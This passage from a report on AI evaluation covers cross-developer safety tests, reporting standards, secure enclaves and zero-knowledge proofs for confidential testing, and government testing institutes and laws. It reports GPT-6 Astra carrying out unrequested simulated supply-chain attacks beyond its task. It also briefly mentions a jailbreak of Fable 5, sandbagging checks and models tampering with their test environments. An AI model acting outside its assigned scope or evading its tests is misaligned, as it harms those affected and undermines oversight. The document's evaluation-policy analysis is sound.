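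The developers relaxed some safety filters for each other, which made it easier to compare how the models themselves behave, but the results are a much weaker guide to how the products behave. For example, a filter in ChatGPT might have blocked a dangerous request that GPT-4.1 answered in the test.

The choice of Claude as judge could also have affected the scores. Claude usually couldn't see which model it was scoring, but Bansal and Maini's experiment showed that a language model may prefer answers in its own style. Any such bias would presumably have favoured Anthropic's models, which makes o3's good results more convincing and the poor results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 slightly less so.

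Bowman and colleagues emphasized broad impressions over precise comparisons, partly because they had more access to their own models and more experience with them. They also warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Even the broad ranking isn't entirely consistent. In their summary, they group o4-mini with o3 as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but in a later passage they group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.

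OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude models show why scoring rules matter. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the Claude models often refused to answer in tests for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false). Suppose a cautious model answers only 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong. The cautious model is wrong on 6% of the questions and the bold one on 25%. As a share of the answers they gave, the error rates are 20% and 25%. The bold model also gave 75 correct answers, while the cautious one gave 24. An evaluator could defend any of these measures, but they lead to quite different comparisons.

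### What the reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of three recent standards. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge in developers' model reports. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it.

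Several criteria affect how well results can be compared. The report must identify the version tested, list the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them, and describe the prompts, sampling methods and tools. It must also give a confidence interval or similar measure for scores and disclose any change to a test's recommended method. Such a disclosure would have alerted readers to the problem with the virology scores. For full credit, the report must also estimate how the tested version's capability differs from that of the released model, and state the limits on time or tokens and the number of runs.

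STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party, such as a government institute, provides a relevant statement and the report confirms that this party has received the details. Readers still can't use the missing settings to match two tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* measured how three reports from spring 2025 compared with STREAM. The counts include criteria that a report only partly met:

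- OpenAI's o3: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a test with long-form answers.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro: at most 5 of 19 for any test.

Between them, the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM didn't exist when the companies published these reports, so the figures are a baseline and don't measure compliance. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so the average report probably met fewer criteria. Reporting may have improved since.

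The missing details can matter a lot. Gemini's report compared the model's scores with those of other Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When the researchers added expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is also imperfect, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one.

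The second standard is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of what another can do. *Best Practice* also advises evaluators to record the metric, the model's version and provider, its reasoning effort and its safeguards, to report uncertainty, and to keep full logs. It recommends using separate questions for elicitation and scoring, as UK AISI does.

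The document also warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different settings, and some versions may perform worse. It advises evaluators to look into large differences between their results and the developer's published scores. An unreleased model may have no published scores to check against.

However, it excludes tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, so it doesn't fully cover any of the three cases above. How much evaluators should disclose and how flexible report templates should be were still open questions after the network's meeting in late 2025, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

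OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 covers agents and asks evaluators to decide first what they want to claim. To estimate the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of a realistic attacker. The playbook recommends that reports state the claim, the system tested, the budget and the elicitation methods, and describe checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance.

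This is good advice, with two reservations. The list of details to report is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and unlike STREAM, the playbook doesn't require an independent party to vouch for what a report leaves out. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may well be better adapted to it than competitors' models are.

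Neither the network's document nor the playbook comes with a scoring system, so it would be harder to measure whether evaluators follow them.

### Whether evaluators should rank companies

Evaluators have good reasons to be wary of rankings, which look precise even when test conditions differ. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare new results even with scores from its own earlier system cards, because its graders, datasets and policies change. An evaluator may also know one company's models better and draw better performance from them. Public rankings give developers a stronger reason to optimise for the test, and SecureBio tries to prevent this optimisation by reporting only overall statistics.

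Evaluators also have a less creditable reason to avoid comparisons, which is that rankings annoy the companies that come last. METR avoided inviting comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It may have had to do this to get four of them to take part, but the public benefits only if the extra access is more valuable than the missing comparison.

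However, customers have to choose a model, and regulators have to decide which developers to examine first. If the best-informed evaluators won't compare companies, other people will do it with whatever numbers they can find, as happened in the misleading comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A ranking by a third party can avoid some of these problems and still mislead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists average scores for six companies' models on the same five safety tests. GPT-5 came first with 0.98 and Grok-4 last with 0.84. Most of the spread comes from one test, HarmBench, on which scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Without it, the gap between the best and worst averages shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ties with GPT-5 for first place. Customers who care about harmful requests can look at the HarmBench scores directly,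 and other customers can probably ignore the ranking.

One can also compare companies' testing practices rather than their models' scores. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did no tests for chemical risks. Evaluators could publish such information for every developer without disclosing any test content or results.

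Ranking models is most justified when one evaluator has tested them all under the same conditions and the differences in their results are clearly larger than the uncertainty. If the differences aren't clearly larger, the evaluator can say that the models are too close to rank.

### What private results still allow

The simplest way to compare models is for one evaluator to run the same test on all of them, which doesn't require showing anyone else the questions. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio compared two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with leading models from other developers and found that the GPT-5.5 versions were among the best on its tests of biological knowledge. But OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the test, so the comparison is fair only if other companies' filters didn't lower their models' scores. When the evaluator changes the test, it also has to rerun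 the older models, as METR did when it expanded its time-horizon tasks and moved to new software.

If two evaluators have different secret tests, they can each add the same reference model. Suppose Model A scores 70% on the first test, where the reference model scores 50%. Model B scores 80% on the second test, where the reference model scores 70%. B has the higher score, but its test was easier. A standard way to adjust for this is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtract the reference model's value:

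Model A: ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.85

Model B: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.54

A is further ahead of the reference model on this measure, so it is probably stronger. The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that the questions within each are about equally hard. It is also imprecise because it combines the errors in four scores. With 200 questions in each test, the difference of 0.31 between A and B has a standard error of about the same size, so it could easily be due to chance. The evaluators would need around 800 questions per test, or several reference models, to be reasonably confident.

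A model with downloadable weights makes a good reference because its developer can't change or withdraw the copies people already have. The evaluators would still have to run it with the same settings.

Evaluators can publish their settings and uncertainty without publishing any questions. A report might state that the released version of a model, with its biology filters off and no tools, correctly answered 61% of 200 private questions (95% confidence interval: 54% to 68%), with one attempt and up to 50,000 tokens per question. That gives another evaluator most of what it needs to judge whether its own result is comparable. Confidentiality agreements don't have to prevent this. METR published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the intervals for two of them and the scoring rule behind each, in a report that OpenAI had the right to block.

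## Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

An evaluator can publish its settings, the score and the margin of error, but readers still have to trust that it ran the test as described. They could check this if they had the model and the questions, but neither is likely to be released. The developer wants to protect the weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and the evaluator wants to use its questions again.

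The evaluator usually takes the risk of exposing its test by sending its questions through the developer's API. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a test.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor. *Auditor in a box* describes its two guarantees as confidentiality (the machine's owner can't read the enclave's memory) and integrity (outsiders can check which program the enclave is running).

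Both guarantees depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

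The chip shows which program is running by computing a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. The chip signs the hashes and sends them out. This process is called remote attestation. Unlike a company attestation, it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty about which code ran.

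With PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, an evaluation in an enclave goes roughly as follows:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side requests a remote attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
3. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
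4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed output to one side or both.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, which do ordinary arithmetic and can't send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the hidden parts can't send its questions out.

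This protects the questions from theft, but it doesn't ensure that the hidden code allows a fair test. A developer could presumably make the model more cautious during the test than it is for customers, using only approved functions.

### The trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks.

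OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot, from 2024, in which OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic on an H100 enclave. The pilot used GPT-2, an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset, so there were no real secrets to protect.

The 2026 trial used a commercial model and unpublished questions. No model had ever processed AVERI's questions, which came from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate safety test and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

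| Party | What it contributed | What it could see | What the setup hid from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Model, inference code and cloud enclave | AVERI's confidential report | Both evaluators' questions and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Evaluation and grading | MLCommons' reserve questions and the model's answers | Weights and some inference code |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own questions | Its questions and presumably the answers | Weights |
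| MLCommons | Reserve questions | Its questions | Weights |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or responses. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of AI governance news, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run. AVERI, which took no payment, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method but no safety score for the model.

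Trask and colleagues report three ways the trial fell short of their design. Google's engineers would have had to rewrite too much of the model's code to use only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all of that code or check it all against the approved list. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it and get an identical hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

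Trask and colleagues say the enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In this trial the cloud provider was also the developer, so AVERI relied on Google's machines and Google's verification service to keep its questions from Google. This still seems better than sending the questions through an ordinary API in plain text, but an evaluator that seriously distrusted Google would want someone else to run the enclave or verify the report. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype with separately verifiable roots of trust on commercially available hardware, although its test used a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B.

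The trial also didn't cover the harder technical cases. The model fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU), an NVIDIA H100, and was no longer Google's newest small model, since Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Trask and colleagues report no long tasks with tools, examination of the model's internals or attempts to break into the enclave. They hope enclaves will eventually help with tests of advanced hacking ability, because a model that tampered with its own test environment would change the hash and halt the test. This may be optimistic, because the chip hashes software as it loads, so a later change might not affect the hash.

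Enclaves have technical weaknesses. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could produce convincing signatures for a machine that offers no protection. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites research on side channels (indirect clues to what a chip is doing), active attacks and memory aliasing, which misleads the processor about where data is stored. Users can refuse attestations from chips with outdated firmware, but that only helps once someone has found and fixed the weakness.

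### What enclaves cost

The technical report on the Gemini trial gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, which is NVIDIA's own figure from 2023, not a measurement from the trial. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran paired tests on NVIDIA's newer B200 processors and found that a correctly configured enclave reduced throughput by a low single-digit percentage.

Overhead is higher when testers examine a model's internals. The think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves across eight H200 processors and recorded its activations with an open-source tool from UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report an overhead of 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. They work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclaves and sells such services. Their more detailed table gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1,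 so the 38% seems to come from another configuration.

Most of the overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each new token, which keeps this traffic low. The interpretability tool can't copy out activations during a replay, so it makes the main processor send every instruction separately.

The same table shows that the enclave adds less time than the interpretability tool does. In one configuration, a workload outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds in normal operation and 1.567 seconds with the tool, about three and a half times as long. Running the workload and tool inside the enclave raised the time to 2.168 seconds. An evaluator with enough computing time to study a model's internals therefore probably has enough to do it in an enclave.

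For now, people's time seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A standard procedure that several developers had already approved would presumably reduce the work both require.

### Committing to a test or result in advance

Publishing a hash is much cheaper and needs no special hardware. Suppose an evaluator finishes a test on 3 March and expects the developer to spend a month reviewing the report. The evaluator publishes a hash of the results file that day. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the results. An evaluator can commit to its questions in the same way before it tests a model.

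The file has to include a long piece of random text. If the evaluator hashed only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities to find the match. With the random text included, there are too many possibilities to try.

Hashes can also help outsiders check a secret test. Suppose an evaluator hashes each of 200 questions separately, and an independent expert then picks 20 at random for the evaluator to reveal. If 10 of the 200 are faulty, the expert has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them. The evaluator has to retire the 20 revealed questions but can keep using the rest.

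*Hashmarks* proposes a protocol for testing models on dangerous subjects without exposing the correct answers. An evaluator could publish a hash of each answer, then hash the model's reply and check whether the two hashes match. This works best when the answer has one exact wording and is hard to guess, because a correct reply worded differently would fail, and attackers could find a short answer by hashing every likely candidate.

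A hash can't show that the file was accurate. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of security tests for AI agents, used hashes to lock records of an independent review. It acknowledges that claims about the reviewers' identities and independence rest on the authors' own statements in those records. A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of several results and later reveal only the one it liked. Requiring a single hash in a public register for each evaluation would make this much harder.

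### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything more. An AI developer might prove that it has weights matching a published commitment, and that a model with those weights gave answers matching the key on 166 of 200 specific questions. A reader could then be confident in the 83% score without seeing the weights.

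To produce the proof, the developer runs the model and turns each step of the calculation into mathematical constraints. The proof shows that all the constraints hold, and a false step would almost certainly make the reader's check fail. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes this more manageable by proving each layer of the model separately and linking each layer's output to the next layer's input with hashes.

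Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of the original problem. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps the weights private but makes the questions public. The developer has to run the model on the questions, so the evaluator can't easily hide them. But if the developer commits to its weights before the evaluator reveals the questions, that model can't have trained on them unless they had already leaked. The evaluator can't rely on the same questions for the developer's next model, because the developer could train it on them.

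The computation these proofs require has fallen quickly, but researchers report it in ways that are hard to compare. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for three sizes of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system called zkLLM. *Sable* (2026) presents a newer system and compares it with several others. The figures in the table all come from researchers' own tests, run on different hardware.

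| Proof system | Model | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | 104, 222 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 seconds; number of tokens unknown | *Sable* |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds, plus 2.4 seconds to check | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
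| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | About 0.4 seconds per token | Calculated from *Sable* |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | Calculated from *Sable* |

At the rate in the table, zkLLM would take about 13 minutes to prove 2,000 tokens from the 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of about 18 days, which comes from multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000. But 803 seconds is about 13 minutes, so it seems to be the time for a whole passage of around 2,000 tokens, and the 18-day estimate is much too high.

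At these rates, a test with 200 questions and 1,000 tokens per question would take zkLLM about 22 hours on the 13-billion-parameter model. Sable would take roughly 50 to 80 minutes on the 32-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. Long agent tasks would take far more time. A single attempt with 100 million tokens, the highest token limit UK AISI gave models for its simulated cyberattack, would take Sable 18 to 28 days on one GPU, and probably longer because proofs are slower when the model has more text to process.

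*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a shortcut that takes milliseconds. The developer commits to all of the model's internal values during a run, then reveals some of them for checking. The shortcut relies on weaker assumptions than a full cryptographic proof, and it lets the reader see the revealed values.

With a proof, unlike an enclave, readers don't have to trust a chip manufacturer or cloud provider. But the proof covers only the calculation. If human experts grade the answers, readers still have to trust the grading, and if another model grades them, the developer would need a second proof for that model.

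### From the tested model to the deployed one

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that one benefit of an enclave is that auditors know they are testing "the correct weights". Auditors can know this only if they already have a trustworthy hash of those weights. Trask and colleagues don't describe any step that compared the Gemini weights in the enclave with those serving customers, so the trial seems to have relied on Google to ensure that they matched.

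To close the gap, the developer would have to prove which model it is running every time a customer uses it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes using enclaves so users can verify that they are talking to a model that passed an audit. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for commercial APIs, and the developer's published commitment fixes the weights. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 32 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, and twice that with an additional matrix. Even then, customers would need separate evidence about the system prompt and safety filters.

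These techniques don't improve the test itself. An enclave would have run FrontierMath's faulty problems as written and signed the result. Readers would still need the information about a test's quality and limits that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to share.

Elicitation may suffer too. Testers usually have to adjust their tools or code after trying the model, and in an enclave the developer must approve each code change. An evaluator with a few days of access might stop after two or three attempts, and the proof of its score would be just as valid as if it had spent a month eliciting the model's best performance.

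A proof also does not oblige anyone to publish the result. PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the output, and the side hosting the enclave can switch the enclave off before the test finishes. Contracts or laws have to determine whether the public sees the score.

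## Confidential testing for governments and legal duties to publish

A government evaluator's findings can lead to a restriction on a model even if nobody publishes the report, while those of a private evaluator have little effect unless the developer or the public pays attention to them.

### What a government tester adds

The first advantage is access to secret information. To judge whether a model makes an attack easier, a tester has to know what currently stops people from carrying it out, and some of that information is classified. UK AISI points out that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it.

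The American counterpart is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, CAISI announced that its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

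The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents from a developer, run its own tests on the model and impose fines. UK AISI and the American centre have no such powers and test only what developers agree to give them.

Officials can act on a report that the public never sees. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found what they considered a jailbreak that could make Anthropic's Fable 5 model reveal weaknesses in software. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive then discussed it with US officials. The government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, as The Record reports. The Commerce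 Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

The government acted quickly, but outsiders had little way to judge whether it should have. Anthropic said the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, neither of which faced comparable restrictions. The security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that Amazon's supposed bypass was only the work of finding and fixing flaws that defenders do every day. Officials may have had a good answer to this, but no public report included one.

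### How the institutes get models and report on them

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

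The developer is usually the first to hear about a problem. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that British and American government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the companies could then address. UK AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before a model's release.

But a government tester may know things it can't tell the developer. UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security. It also wants to give companies enough information to trust its results without revealing its full methods. A developer could therefore learn that its model is dangerous in some way without learning exactly how the institute knows, which would make the problem harder to fix.

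Neither institute has to publish its results. When UK AISI first published results, in May 2024, it replaced the models' names with colours. It has since become more open, and in September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, and these attacks took place entirely in a simulation.

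This disclosure names the models, gives a rate for each and states that the filters were off, which makes it more useful than a statement that the newer model "sometimes exceeded its scope". But the two rates don't show how often the released product would attempt such an attack, since the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. They also don't show what the institute told OpenAI before the release or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

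The United States has published less. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, but had published only a few. One of the best-known public reports, from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. That finding may well be right, but part of CAISI's job is to inform the government about international competition in AI, and readers who see mostly results that favor American companies can't tell whether the unpublished ones are less favorable.

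The centre is more open about its methods. On 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user. It has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

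Scale keeps the DualChem data private to prevent contamination, and argues that governments need their own tests for the same reason. The government chose the subject, but the test still has the same conflict of interest as Scale's public leaderboard.

Even the rules of American government testing are partly secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A White House official said the framework was finished by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.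 Some of the documents might help an attacker, but a framework for voluntary tests very likely contains some material fit to publish.

### When the US held models back from Britain

British access became uncertain when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

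Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Either US authorities tested Astra before the British did, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

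The reports describe this as a request for American review first, though people often call it a ban. In practice the difference may be small. If testers normally get a week or two before a launch and American officials use all of it, British testers receive the model when everyone else does. The companies also had good reason to comply, because the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign users only three months earlier.

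On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US had relented and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment, so most of the public evidence comes from the British side.

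In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan is cautious about how long this will last, saying that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had been blunter in September, calling any British strategy that relied on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

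He may be too pessimistic, since developers want British approval and British customers. But the episode shows that a government can lose access to models without doing anything wrong. UK AISI lost access even though it is the best-funded body of its kind and had agreed in 2024 to share model access with its American counterpart (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*).

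Politics affects the American centre more directly. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as its director after four days in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The centre also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can redirect it fairly easily. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the broader concern that treating AI models as national security assets weakens the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight.

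### What the law requires

Legislation could give the public a more reliable record than voluntary testing does. The table compares the main laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, as introduced in July 2026.

| Law | Who must test | Who receives the full report | What the public receives | Grounds for redaction | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, often with outside evaluators under the Code | The AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
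| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, under their own published safety frameworks | Nobody routinely; the state emergency office gets incident reports and summaries on internal use | The framework, and a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Nobody routinely; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | Much as in California | Much as in California | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
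| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Frontier developers; the largest also need a licensed outside verifier | The verifier reviews the evidence; the Commerce Department gets incident and risk reports | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | None yet | $1 million per violation per day |

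Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits, but only from 2028.

Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who assess AI. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have the state approve private organisations to certify the safety of AI models. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. Neither version would require a developer to publish an evaluation, so neither bill is in the table.

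The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they are complying by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign have to show it in some other way. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed model report, normally unredacted, by the time they release the model. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

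Suppose a developer discovers that its safety filter lets through 12% of requests for help with weapons. Under the EU's Code, the developer should report this figure to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence, test the model and require the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The public might read only that the developer had identified some remaining risk and taken steps to reduce it.

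In California, the developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment, but might be able to remove the 12% figure to protect public safety. It would have to describe the type of information removed and give the reason, as far as it safely could, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This description resembles the redaction statement in AEF-1, except that the developer writes it. No official would automatically receive the missing figure. The state attorney general could sue if the published report was false or misleading, but would first need a reason to suspect this.

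The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large frontier developer. A developer might pay that to avoid an embarrassing disclosure, although a public lawsuit would also be embarrassing.

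### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord of September 2026 is much less specific than any of these laws. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

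The Accord does not specify most of the terms that matter for confidentiality, such as how much the auditor can see, who can remove material from the report and whether the public gets a version. OpenAI has cited its embedded assessments as support for its commitments, and another company could cite a much weaker arrangement in the same way.

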